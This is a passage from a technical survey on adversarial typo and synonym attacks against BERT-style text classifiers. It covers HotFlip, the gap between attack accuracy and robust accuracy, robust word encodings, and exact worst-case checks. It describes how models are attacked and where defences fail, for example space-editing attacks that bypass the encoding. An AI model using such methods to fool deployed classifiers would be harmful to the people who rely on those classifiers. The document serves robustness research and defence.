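Abad Rocamora and colleagues could not finish the exact check at two edits. For AG-News with p = 2, attack accuracy was 46.47% and LipsLev's certified accuracy was 13.93%, so robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures. It is probably closer to 46.47%, because the networks score stretches of five or ten characters and add up the results. Two edits that are far apart therefore have nearly separate effects, and an attack that chooses them one at a time should work well.

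This reasoning does not apply to BERT, which computes each subword's vector from the whole sentence, so one typo can change the effect of another. ED1 also allows an edit in every word rather than one or two per sentence. The close match in the table is therefore weak evidence that an attack on BERT comes close to the true worst case.

### Surviving HotFlip and surviving every typo

Huang and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2019. They also used small convolutional networks that read letters, but allowed up to three keyboard-neighbour replacements per SST review. They attacked the networks with HotFlip, which uses a network's gradients to estimate which replacements would increase its error most, and then checked every permitted version of each review.

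The comparison covers four ways of training the network. Normal training used only clean reviews, data augmentation added random typos, and adversarial training added typos selected with HotFlip. Certified training used interval bounds to make the network easier to certify. The figures are percentages of test reviews.

| Training | Standard | After HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
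| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training gave the highest accuracy under HotFlip, 74.9% against 73.1% for certified training, but its robust accuracy was only 25.8%. About two thirds of the reviews that the adversarially trained network classified correctly under HotFlip had some other permitted version that it got wrong. Presumably the network had learned to resist the kinds of typo that HotFlip finds, which would make HotFlip a poor test of it.

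Some of the missed failures were simple. HotFlip was allowed to change three letters of the negative review "you 've seen them a million times ." but failed to change the network's prediction. The exhaustive check found that changing one letter, turning "seen" into "sern", made the prediction positive.

The gap was smaller in the other experiments of Huang and colleagues. With up to two letter replacements in AG-News texts, the adversarially trained network classified 85.5% of texts correctly after the HotFlip attack and 81.6% correctly in every version. With synonym substitutions in SST reviews, which gave at most 5,136 versions of a review, the scores were 76.8% and 74.6%. They observe that the gap for SST was wider on the letter surface, which is larger, than on the synonym surface. But the gap also depends on the classifier, because the network given certified training had no gap on the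 same letter surface. A researcher therefore cannot estimate the gap for one defence and subtract it from the attack accuracy of another.

Even specialists can confuse attack accuracy with robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues write that the certified training of Huang and colleagues achieved a robust accuracy of 74.9% on SST-2. In the original table, 74.9% is the attack accuracy of the adversarially trained network, and the robust accuracy of certified training is 73.1%. The error does not favour the method of Jones and colleagues, which they present as better than 74.9%.

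### What "guarantee" means

A robust accuracy of 62.07% is specific to one classifier, one set of test examples and one attack surface. A better attack within that surface cannot lower it, but a larger surface or a different set of examples can.

For new texts, the figure is an estimate with sampling error. With 1,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error around 62.07% is about three percentage points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked only 50 articles in their fake-news dataset because each took more than 15 minutes to check. With p = 1, the classifier was right on every version of 46 of them, or 92%, but the 95% interval for new articles runs from about 81% to 97%. Both intervals assume that new texts come from the same source as the test set.

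Sampling works for texts but fails for typos because robust accuracy takes an average over texts but a minimum over the versions of each text. A random sample estimates an average well, since one unusual text hardly changes it. But one unusual version can change a minimum from 1 to 0, and a random sample may miss that version.

When the correct label of a new message is unknown, a proof can show only that the classifier gives every permitted version the same label, which may still be wrong. For example, a spam filter is stable on a spam message if it lets every permitted version through.

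## Building an encoding that absorbs typos

The encoding-based defence of Jones and colleagues puts a fixed encoding function, α, in front of the classifier, so that the prediction for a sentence x becomes

f_α(x) = g(α(x)).

The classifier g can be BERT or any other model. It receives only the code α(x), so misspelt versions that share a code get the same label.

The encoding handles one word at a time. A map π gives each word a code, and the code of the sentence is the list of its words' codes:

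α(x) = [π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(x_L)]

Jones and colleagues train g on encoded sentences in the usual way. They build α without using the labels, so one encoding can serve all six tasks.

Building π means sorting strings into groups that share a symbol. In principle, each group can have any distinct symbol, because g learns from the labelled examples what each symbol implies.

### The word graph

There are infinitely many strings, so Jones and colleagues start from a finite vocabulary. They take the 100,000 most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English that also appear in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. The encoding does not use the vectors themselves.

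They then treat the vocabulary as a graph. Each word is a point, and an edge joins two words if some string is a permitted version of both. "At" and "aunt" have an edge because "aut" is "at" with an extra "u" and also "aunt" without its "n". An edge can therefore join words two edits apart.

Finding the edges takes little computation. An eight-letter word has at most 338 versions under ED1, so 100,000 such words have at most about 34 million in total. A program can list them all and add an edge between any two words that share a version.

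Next, we divide the vocabulary into clusters and give each cluster one code. But before choosing the clusters, we need a rule for strings outside the vocabulary, which include most typos.

### Codes for unknown strings

If an unknown string is a permitted typo of one or more vocabulary words, it gets the code of the most frequent one. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", so it gets the code of "at". If the string is not a permitted typo of any vocabulary word, it gets the code OOV, for "out of vocabulary".

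If "at" and "abet" have different codes, an adversary can use the typo "aet" to change the code of one of them, whichever code "aet" receives. If "aet" receives the code of "at", the typo affects only "abet", which is a rare word.

The rule doesn't cover typos that are themselves vocabulary words, because these keep their own codes. For example, one edit turns "about" into "abort", and π then returns the code for "abort", even though "about" is far more frequent. The edit therefore changes the code unless the two words share a cluster.

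A typo can also change the code of a word outside the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contained only "at", "abet", "about", "aunt" and "abrupt", "abbot" would have the code OOV, but its typo "abot" would have the code of "about". A permitted typo can never give a vocabulary word the code OOV, because the typo always has at least that word as a neighbour.

### Stability against fidelity

Jones and colleagues use those five words to illustrate how to choose clusters. The words form a chain of shared typos:

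| Shared typo | Could come from |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
| auet | aunt, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| aboupt | about, abrupt |

If each word has its own code, g can distinguish all five, but the adversary can change some of the codes. "Aunt" becomes "aut", which has the same code as "at", and "abrupt" becomes "aboupt", which has the same code as "about". If all five words share one code, no typo can change it, but g can't distinguish "about" from "aunt".

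Stability is high when the typos of a word reach few codes. The set of reachable codes of a word w is

B_π(w) = {π(w̃) : w̃ ∈ B(w)},

and the stability of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = −Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) |B_π(wᵢ)|,

where ρ(wᵢ) is the frequency of the word wᵢ as a share of all occurrences of vocabulary words, and |B_π(wᵢ)| is the number of codes it can reach. The minus sign makes a higher score better. Every word reaches at least one code and the frequencies add up to 1, so the best possible score is −1.

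Weighting by frequency matters because common words have more near neighbours. In *How Difficult is it to Develop a Perfect Spell-checker?*, Choudhury, Thomas and colleagues linked any two of the 10,000 most frequent English words that were a single edit apart. The average number of neighbours more than doubled when they weighted each word by its frequency. Their edits could change a word's first or last letter, so the figures don't apply directly to ED1, but they suggest that typos collide most often among the words people use most.

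Fidelity is harder to define, because the information a classifier needs depends on its task. Jones and colleagues note that a classifier can treat 2 and 6 alike when predicting whether a number is even, but must tell them apart when predicting the remainder after division by 3. They want an encoding that works for many tasks, so they cautiously assume that any difference between words may matter.

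Their formula gives each word wᵢ an indicator vector vᵢ, a list of 100,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position i. The vector of a cluster, μ, is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. Fidelity measures how far the words lie from the vectors of their clusters:

Fid(C) = −Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here c(i) is the cluster that contains wᵢ. If every word has its own cluster, all the distances are 0 and fidelity reaches its maximum of 0.

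The weighting reflects what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every training sentence with that code contains "at", so g learns to treat the code as "at". It then handles sentences with "at" almost as well as it would without the shared code, and does worse only on the few sentences with "abet".

With indicator vectors, all pairs of words are equally different. Merging "moving" with "moping" therefore receives the same penalty as merging two synonyms of the same frequencies, although the first could hide the sentiment of a film review. Jones and colleagues note that word vectors could replace indicator vectors, but they preferred not to make further assumptions about which words are similar.

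### Connected components

Their first method, connected component encodings, maximises stability. It puts two words in the same cluster whenever a chain of edges connects them. The five example words all end up together because edges link "aunt" to "at", "at" to "abet", "abet" to "about", and "about" to "abrupt".

This gives each vocabulary word exactly one reachable code. Any typo of a word w takes its code from a word that shares the typo with w. That word has an edge to w, so it is in the same cluster and has the same code. A typo that is itself a vocabulary word also has an edge to w, so it has the same code too.

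Connected components are the finest clusters that give a stability of −1. If two words share a typo but have different codes, the typo's code can match only one of them, so the other word can be encoded in two ways. Putting the whole vocabulary into one cluster would also give a stability of −1, but connected components lose the least fidelity.

Long chains of edges could still ruin the method by joining a large part of the vocabulary into one cluster. In *The orthographic similarity structure of English words*, Siew (2018) linked any two of 40,468 English words if inserting, deleting or substituting one letter, including the first or last, turned one into the other, so "cat" was linked to "hat", "chat" and "at". The largest connected component contained 11,365 words, or 28% of the total. Sharing a typo is a looser condition than being one edit apart, so a word graph like that of Jones and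 colleagues would probably have an even larger component if it allowed typos in the first and last letters.

Requiring typos to keep a word's first and last letters prevents this. Two words can then share a typo only if they have the same first and last letters, so "cat" and "hat" cannot be connected by an edge or a chain of edges. The 26 possible first letters and 26 possible last letters divide the vocabulary into up to 676 groups, and every component lies inside one group. Jones and colleagues justify the rule by research on reading, but it also makes their encoding much more useful.

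Long chains can still form within a group. The words "act", "ant", "apt" and "art" all begin with "a" and end with "t", and each has an edge to "at".

### What it costs to merge two words

"At" and "about" share no typo, and they belong to the same component only because "abet" has an edge to each. Giving two of the most common English words the same code for the sake of "abet" seems wasteful, and the fidelity formula quantifies the waste.

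Take two words with frequencies ρ₁ and ρ₂, each in its own cluster, and merge them. The vector of the new cluster is

μ = (ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂).

The squared distance from v₁ to μ is 2ρ₂² / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)², and from v₂ to μ it is 2ρ₁² / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)². Multiplying each by the frequency of its word and adding the results gives the loss of fidelity:

cost = (2ρ₁ρ₂² + 2ρ₂ρ₁²) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)² = 2ρ₁ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)

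If the second word is much rarer than the first, the penalty for merging them is close to 2ρ₂. The penalty for merging a rare word into a common one is therefore small, however common the second word's partner is. If both words have the same frequency ρ, the penalty is ρ, which is large for two common words.

Suppose the five example words make up the whole vocabulary, with frequencies of 0.6 for "at", 0.36 for "about", 0.025 for "aunt", 0.01 for "abrupt" and 0.005 for "abet". The penalty for merging "abet" with "at" is 2 × 0.6 × 0.005 / 0.605, or about 0.01. The penalty for merging "about" with "at" is 2 × 0.6 × 0.36 / 0.96, or 0.45, about 45 times as much.

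For a cluster of any size, the total loss is m(1 − Σ(ρᵢ/m)²), where m is the combined frequency of its words. The bracketed expression is the probability that two words drawn from the cluster in proportion to their frequencies are different. A cluster in which one word accounts for almost all occurrences loses little, even if it contains many other words.

### Agglomerative clustering

The second method, agglomerative cluster encodings, gives up some stability for a gain in fidelity. It looks for a clustering with a high value of

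Φ(C) = γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0, only stability counts and the result is the connected components. As γ approaches 1, only fidelity counts and every word keeps its own code.

There are far too many possible clusterings to try them all, so the method is greedy. It starts with each word in its own cluster, merges the two clusters whose merger raises Φ the most, and repeats until no merger would raise Φ. It considers only pairs of clusters with at least one edge between them. It may not find the best clustering, because an early merger can rule out a better combination later.

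Jones and colleagues write in their main text that they "approximately minimize" Φ, and the pseudocode in their appendix merges the pair that reduces Φ the most. But by their own formulas, Stab and Fid are both negative and get closer to zero as the encoding improves, so the method has to maximise Φ, as they say when describing the merging steps in the main text. The pseudocode works if Φ has the opposite sign.

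With the illustrative frequencies and γ = 0.3, the method merges "at" with "aunt", then merges "about" with "abrupt", and finally adds "abet" to the cluster containing "at". The table compares this result with the two extremes.

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | −1.000 | −0.510 | −0.853 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.005 | −0.077 | −0.727 |
| Every word separate | −1.050 | 0 | −0.735 |

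In the middle row, only "abet" can reach two codes, because its typo "abot" has the code of "about". Merging the two remaining clusters would remove this weakness and raise the stability term of Φ by 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035. But it would lower the fidelity term by about 0.13, so the method stops, leaving "at" and "about" with different codes.

Clusters in different connected components never have an edge between them, so each component can be handled separately. The published code from Jones and colleagues computes the components first and then splits the merging between two parallel jobs.

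They chose γ = 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on the development set of SST-2, the film-review task, and used the same value for the other five tasks.

### How readily γ = 0.3 merges words

The formulas imply that γ = 0.3 still favours merging quite strongly. Suppose a common word and a rarer one each have their own cluster but share a typo, which has the common word's code. Merging the clusters means the rarer word can reach one fewer code, which raises Φ by at least 0.7ρ₂, where ρ₂ is the rarer word's frequency. The loss of fidelity is always below 2ρ₂, so it lowers Φ by less than 0.6ρ₂. The merger therefore always raises Φ, even if both words are common, and the same is true for any γ up to one third.

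The case for merging is even stronger when one word is a typo of the other, as with "about" and "abort". A typo can give each word the other's code, so merging them makes both more stable and raises Φ for any γ below two thirds.

A large loss of fidelity is therefore not enough on its own to keep two common words in separate clusters. "At" and "about" stay in separate clusters because they share no typo. By the time the method considers merging these clusters, doing so would reduce the number of reachable codes only for "abet", while the loss of fidelity would affect every sentence with "at" or "about".

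*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example of how much the encoding can change a sentence. In a news item about the television presenter Alex Trebek, "host of Jeopardy!" becomes "heart of jeopardy!", "a minor heart attack" becomes "a mother heart attack", and "Los Angeles" becomes "less angeles". "Host" and "heart" share no typo, but they are connected because each shares one with "heat".

The encoded sentence looks worse to a person than it is for the classifier, because BERT trains on encoded text and can learn that "heart" sometimes means "host". The encoding still loses information, so BERT must work out which meaning applies from the rest of the sentence, and here the same code appears twice, for a different word each time.

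Nguyen and Chen also measured the loss, using different definitions from those of Jones and colleagues. They define fidelity as the share of words in the processed text that match the original clean text, averaged over copies with increasing numbers of typos. The agglomerative encoding scored 0.678, compared with 0.910 for their own method, FiRo. This measure somewhat exaggerates the harm because it counts a word as lost whenever its code is a different word, even if g could recover the meaning.

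### Context

FiRo partly resembles the encoding. For each input word, it picks one of the vocabulary words that are one edit away, but it also takes the two adjacent words into account. Nguyen and Chen argue that the encoding loses fidelity because it ignores context. In "a minor heart attack", the neighbouring words could indeed help rule out "mother".

With π, a typo can change only the code of the word that contains it. The drawback of FiRo's use of context is that a typo can also change the output for the words on either side, so the possible outputs for different words are no longer independent. Jones and colleagues don't think context and robust encodings are incompatible in principle, and they call building a stable encoding that uses context an interesting problem for future work.

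They make a similar point about typo correctors. A perfect corrector would be better than any clustering because it would restore every word. But real correctors make mistakes that can depend on the exact typo, so finding the worst case would again require trying every misspelt version of the sentence.

### Ordinary words as codes

Jones and colleagues use the most frequent word of each cluster as its code. In the five-word example, "aunt" and "abet" both become "at", and "abrupt" becomes "about". The codes are English words because BERT learned a great deal about such words in pre-training, and none of it would apply to an arbitrary symbol such as "cluster 4,071". Any set of distinct symbols could serve as codes if g learned everything from the labelled examples.

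The most frequent word is a sensible choice to represent a cluster because it is usually the word the writer intended. The encoding replaces only the rarer words in each cluster, so much of the encoded text is still ordinary English.

For OOV, they use BERT's mask marker. In pre-training, this marker replaces some of the words in a text and BERT has to predict them, so it is a natural stand-in for a word whose identity is unknown.

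The final code of a sentence is these words and markers in order. BERT's tokenizer can split this code into subwords, and BERT can be fine-tuned on it without changes to its architecture or training procedure. Typos no longer break words into strange subwords, because the tokenizer receives only the codes.

### When a perfect code exists

Whether stability and fidelity conflict depends on the attack surface. If the adversary may only reorder the inner letters of a word, sorting those letters alphabetically and keeping the first and last letters in place gives a code that no such typo can change and that merges very few words. Sperduti and Moreo describe a preprocessing method called BE-sort that does this. It turns "embedding", and any reordering of its inner letters, into "ebddeimng".

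The only words that share such a code are those with the same first and last letters and the same set of inner letters, such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial". Any encoding that fully resists reordering has to merge these pairs anyway, since the adversary can turn one word into the other.

Reordering divides strings into separate groups because it is transitive: if one string is a reordering of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is also a reordering of the third. Sharing an ED1 typo is not transitive. For example, "at" shares one with "abet", and "abet" shares one with "about", but "at" and "about" share none. The groups therefore overlap, so a clustering must either put whole chains of words in one cluster or separate some words that share a typo.

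### Encoding synonyms

The same idea works against an adversary who replaces words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, give groups of synonyms a common code and train the classifier on the encoded text. They find synonyms using GloVe vectors that other researchers had adjusted to move antonyms apart. A word's synonyms are its nearest neighbours within a distance of δ = 0.5, up to a maximum of k = 10.

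Their program goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. A word that has no code yet takes the code of its closest synonym that already has one. If there is no such synonym, the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

The distance δ plays a similar role to γ. If it is too small, many synonyms keep separate codes and the adversary can switch between them, but if it is too large, words with different meanings share a code. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy under attack rose until δ reached 0.5 and then fell.

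With these settings, the encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 92.3% to 89.5%. Three synonym attacks reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to between 24.5% and 40.7%, but BERT with the encoding scored 89.3% under each attack. These are attack accuracies, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Synonyms form overlapping chains just as typos do, and a group of synonyms can get two codes, depending on the order in which the program reaches them. When Wang and colleagues used a random order instead of ordering by frequency, the encoding gave much less protection against the attacks.

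## Computing robust accuracy exactly through the encoding

Versions of a sentence with the same code get the same label, so a researcher needs to run the classifier only once for each code the permitted typos can produce. For "the movie was miserable", this may take a handful of runs instead of 431,842,320.

### The algorithm

Jones and colleagues call the procedure a worst-case attack because it finds an error whenever one exists. Its inputs are a sentence x with words x₁, …, x_L, its correct label y, the word map π and the classifier g.

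1. For each word xᵢ, list the permitted versions B(xᵢ), including xᵢ itself.
2. Apply π to every version and keep the distinct codes. These form the set B_π(xᵢ).
3. Form every sequence that takes one code from each of B_π(x₁), …, B_π(x_L).
4. Run g on each sequence.
5. Count the example as correct only if g returns y every time.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that pass.

Listing and encoding the typos takes little computation because the program handles one word at a time. For "the movie was miserable", it encodes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 strings. The program can also store each word's codes and reuse them, since π is the same for every sentence and task.

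Running g takes most of the time. The program can stop at the first wrong answer, so only robust examples need the full set of runs. If it stores one typo for each code, it can turn any wrong answer back into a misspelt sentence that anyone can use to confirm the error.

### Why the result is exact

Let B_α(x) be the set of codes that the permitted versions of x can produce. The algorithm gives the true robust accuracy because

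B_α(x) = B_π(x₁) × B_π(x₂) × … × B_π(x_L).

To prove this, suppose the adversary submits any sentence x̃ from B(x). Each word x̃ᵢ is a permitted version of xᵢ, so its code is in B_π(xᵢ). The encoding α works word by word, so the code of x̃ is the sequence of these word codes, which is one of the sequences the algorithm tests.

Conversely, every sequence z₁, …, z_L that the algorithm tests is the code of some sentence in B(x). Each zᵢ is the code of at least one permitted version of xᵢ, and the adversary may combine versions freely, so joining one such version for each word gives such a sentence. Any error the algorithm finds is therefore one that the adversary could cause.

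It follows that

min 1[f_α(x̃) = y] over x̃ in B(x) = min 1[g(z) = y] over z in B_α(x),

and averaging over the test set gives robust accuracy on both sides.

The proof also shows that testing extra sequences that no typo can produce gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, like any certified accuracy, because the test may reject a robust sentence. If the test leaves out reachable sequences, it may miss an error, and the result is only an upper bound.

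### Six runs instead of 431,842,320

Suppose "the" can reach only the code T, "movie" can reach M and N, "was" can reach only W, and "miserable" can reach P, Q and R. The code of the unaltered sentence is T M W P. These codes and the answers below are invented.

| Code sequence | Fewest words the adversary must alter | Answer of g |
|---|---|---|
| T M W P | 0 | negative |
| T M W Q | 1 | negative |
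| T M W R | 1 | negative |
| T N W P | 1 | negative |
| T N W Q | 2 | negative |
| T N W R | 2 | positive |

There are 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 sequences, so six runs of g cover all 431,842,320 versions. The review is negative and g misclassifies one of the six sequences, so the example does not count towards robust accuracy.

### Limiting the number of altered words

An adversary who may alter one word can produce only the first four sequences in the table. The classifier gets all four right, so the sentence is robust against that adversary. If the adversary may alter two words, all six sequences are possible.

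The same count works for any budget b, the largest number of words the adversary may alter. An unaltered word keeps its code, so a sequence is reachable within the budget exactly when it differs from α(x) in at most b places. Let mᵢ be the number of codes that the word xᵢ can reach. One of these is its original code, which leaves mᵢ − 1 new ones. If S is the set of words whose codes change, the number of ways to change them is the product of mᵢ − 1 over the words in S. Adding up all the sets of at most b words gives

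N_b = Σ_{|S| ≤ b} Π_{i in S} (mᵢ − 1).

The empty set contributes 1, for the unaltered code. In the example, the values of mᵢ − 1 are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so N₁ = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and N₂ = 4 + 1 × 2 = 6. For a long sentence, it is easier to multiply out Π(1 + (mᵢ − 1)t) and add the coefficients up to tᵇ. Here the product is (1 + t)(1 + 2t) = 1 + 3t + 2t², and the coefficients add up to 1, 4 and 6 for budgets of zero, one and two words.

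A small budget is nearly as harmful as an unlimited one. With agglomerative clusters, Jones and colleagues found that on each of the six tasks, an adversary limited to four words could lower accuracy as far as one who could alter every word. The small number of possible codes helps explain this. Most examples in SST-2 and RTE have fewer than nine reachable code sequences, so at most three words in each of these examples can have more than one code (four such words would give at least 16 sequences). Altering any of the other words doesn't change the classifier's input.

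### What the calculation depends on

The method works only if the adversary edits each word independently, the encoding treats each word separately, all possible typos of a word can be listed, and each word has few possible codes.

With a budget, the edits are no longer independent, but this is a minor problem because the program can leave out the sequences that exceed the budget. Edits to spaces, which the Levenshtein surface of Abad Rocamora and colleagues allows, are a bigger problem. If "the movie" becomes "themovie", the code of the sentence isn't in the product that the algorithm tests.

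Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, measured how much this matters on 500 SST-2 reviews. Their attack altered up to ten words of a review, starting with those most typical of its sentiment, with up to four attempts at each. BERT with agglomerative clusters classified 75.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly and 72.6% after typos inside words. When the attack could also add or remove spaces, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The encoding no longer helped at that point, since BERT without any defence scored 38.8% under the same attack.

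A researcher could extend the algorithm by repeating it for every way of adding or removing one space. The robust accuracy would again be exact for that larger attack surface, but it would probably be low, since nothing makes π's code for "themovie" resemble its codes for "the" and "movie".

Encodings that use context cause a different problem. With FiRo, the context-based method of Nguyen and Chen, the output for "movie" in "the movie was miserable" can depend on typos in three words, which have 78 × 182 × 78 = 1,107,288 combinations, compared with 182 for "movie" alone. A typo in "was" may also change the outputs for "movie" and "miserable" together. Taking every combination of the words' possible outputs would then include sequences that no single misspelt sentence produces, so the computation would give only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

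Listing the typos is easy for ED1, where a nine-letter word has at most 390 versions. It is harder if the adversary may reorder all the inner letters, since a 15-letter word whose 13 inner letters are all different has more than six billion versions. Listing every version of an image is often impossible, because researchers usually treat pixel brightness as continuous. A program does not need a list if it can find the reachable codes another way, or at least find a set that is sure to contain them.

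### When there are too many codes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) had already used such a method for images in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their defence replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few fixed colours, which serve as its codes, and the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε. If the nearest code is at distance d from a pixel, no permitted change can give the pixel a code at distance d + 2ε or more. Chen and colleagues therefore keep all the codes closer than that for each pixel and run the classifier on every combination. Some of these codes may be unreachable, so the result is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

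The experiment tested two encodings on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. It skipped any image with more combinations than a fixed cap and counted it as a failure. The figures are percentages of 10,000 test images.

| Largest change ε | Cap | Over the cap | Proved robust | Some combination misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 0.43 | 97.43 | 2.14 |
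| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 1.30 | 96.43 | 2.27 |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 29.18 | 69.01 | 1.81 |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 74.38 | 24.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 95.67 | 4.31 | 0.02 |

At ε = 0.10 the method proved more images robust than the best certificate that Chen and colleagues knew of, which reached 94.18%. At ε = 0.30 it proved almost no images robust, even though an adversarially trained network behind the two codes kept 97.24% accuracy under an attack of that size. The network may well have been robust on most of these images, but there were too many combinations to check.

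MNIST is an easy case because nearly all of its pixels are close to black or white. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Chen and colleagues used 300 codes and estimated about 300²⁷⁶ combinations for a typical image. Using fewer codes makes different colours indistinguishable and lowers accuracy on clean images. This kind of defence suits words better than colours because most strings of letters are not words, so a typo usually produces a non-word.

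### The cap of 10,000

A text can also have too many possible code sequences to check. If fourteen words in a sentence have two possible codes each, the sentence has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 code sequences, even if every other word has only one code. Jones and colleagues cap the number of sequences at 10,000 and assume that the adversary succeeds on any example above the cap. In their test set, 0.009% of examples exceeded it.

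The robust accuracy published as exact is therefore strictly a lower bound. Over all the test examples pooled together, it can be too low by at most 0.009 percentage points. But the headline figure is an average over six tasks, so a failure in a smaller task lowers it more. Hugging Face lists 40,430 validation examples for QQP and only 277 for RTE. All six test sets together have roughly 60,000 to 70,000 examples, so 0.009% is five or six of them. If all six were in RTE and the classifier was in fact robust on them, the published figure would be about 2.2 points too low for RTE and 0.4 points too low for the average. This is the worst case, but RTE is a likely place for such examples because its texts are long.

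The cap is there for convenience. At 1,000 predictions a second, 16,384 sequences take about 16 seconds, so a researcher who wanted an exact figure could probably let the program run longer on these few examples. With a budget of four altered words, the fourteen-word case has only 1,471 sequences and doesn't reach the cap.

### How often all typos share one code

In the simplest case, every permitted version of an example has the same code. The program then runs g once, and the example is robust if the classifier labels the unaltered text correctly. The table gives the percentage of test examples for which Jones and colleagues found a single code.

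| Encoding | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 86.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 61.9 |
| Agglomerative clusters | 65.6 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

Text length probably explains much of the difference between tasks, because a single word with two codes is enough to exclude an example. If 98% of words could reach only one code, and words were independent, every word would have a single code in 67% of 20-word texts but in only 24% of 70-word texts. The premises in RTE can be much longer than the short reviews in SST-2.

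An example with several codes can still be robust, since g may give all of them the same label. With agglomerative clusters, 34.4% of SST-2 reviews have more than one reachable code, but accuracy is only 2.4 points lower in the worst case than on unaltered text. BERT evidently classifies most of the alternative codes correctly too.

Connected components gives each vocabulary word exactly one reachable code, but a typo can change the code of a word outside the vocabulary, such as a rare surname, from OOV to that of a vocabulary word. This lowers the method's figures, because about 13% of SST-2 examples and 60% of RTE examples contain at least one out-of-vocabulary word whose code the adversary can change.

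Extending the guarantee to unknown strings would make the encoding too coarse to be useful. If no typo could change the code of any string, "brilliant" and "blunt" would have to share a code, because an adversary can turn one into the other by editing one inner letter at a time, and no edit could change the code. The same is true of any two strings with the same first and last letters, so all words of two or more letters would share at most 676 codes, one for each pair of first and last letters. Connected components avoid this by protecting only vocabulary words, so typos can still change the codes of some unknown words.

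### Reordering the inner letters

Unknown words cause no such problem if the adversary may only reorder inner letters. Such reordering never changes a string's first letter, sorted inner letters or last letter, and B(w) is exactly the set of strings that match w in all three.

When Jones and colleagues build connected components for this surface, all vocabulary words with a given invariant go into one cluster, and any unknown string with that invariant takes the cluster's code. If no vocabulary word has the invariant, all strings that share it get the code OOV. Each word therefore has only one reachable code, and so does each sentence. This makes robust accuracy equal to standard accuracy, so it can be computed without listing the reorderings.

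The figures below are percentages. The attack on plain BERT tried five random reorderings of each word and kept the most harmful combinations as it went, so the BERT row gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

| | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unaltered text | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| BERT, under attack | 28.1 | 15.9 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
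| BERT with encoding, standard and robust | 93.2 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 81.4 |

The guarantee lowers standard accuracy by 4.8 points on average, and not at all on MRPC. It does not add to the guarantee for ED1 typos, because Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) build separate clusters for the two surfaces in *ejones313/roben*, the code published with their paper. The classifier that scores 81.4% here is therefore not the one they test against ED1 typos.

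The loss of accuracy is partly due to pairs such as "form" and "from", which share an invariant. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted these collisions in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts containing 100 million words. Of its 1,094,782 distinct words, only 1,372, or about 0.12%, shared an invariant with another word. Collisions are more frequent in running text because some of these words are very common. They appear 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is roughly one in every forty words of the corpus.

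Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences, and BERT scored the correct word above the alternatives 96.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 99.7% for "form" but only 39.1% for "spectre", where it often scored "sceptre" higher. The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, so the test is somewhat easier than classifying text in which every word is a code.

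Collisions are rare and mostly easy to resolve, so they probably do not account for the whole loss on MNLI and RTE. The OOV code may matter more, because it replaces every name and rare word outside the vocabulary, and entailment can depend on whether two names match. Using the sorted string as the code would distinguish these words, but BERT's pre-training would help little with strings such as "ebddeimng".

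Sperduti and Moreo tried this by training small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. After 500,000 steps, the model trained on sorted words averaged 74.4% on the six tasks that Jones and colleagues use, compared with 77.6% for a model trained on normal text. The sorted-word model reached 78.3% after two million steps, but the normal-text model was not trained for that long. On this surface, the sorted-word model's standard accuracies are also its robust accuracies. When Sperduti and Moreo sorted all the letters, including the first and last, about ten times as many words collided and longer training did not help.

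Large language models handle reordered letters fairly well without any encoding, but their design does not guarantee the same output for every ordering. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scrambled words of ten or more letters and compared three Llama models' internal vectors for the scrambled and correct spellings. The last-layer vectors were almost the same when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but when all of them were, the similarity was only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The letter swaps that Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested still caused many wrong answers.

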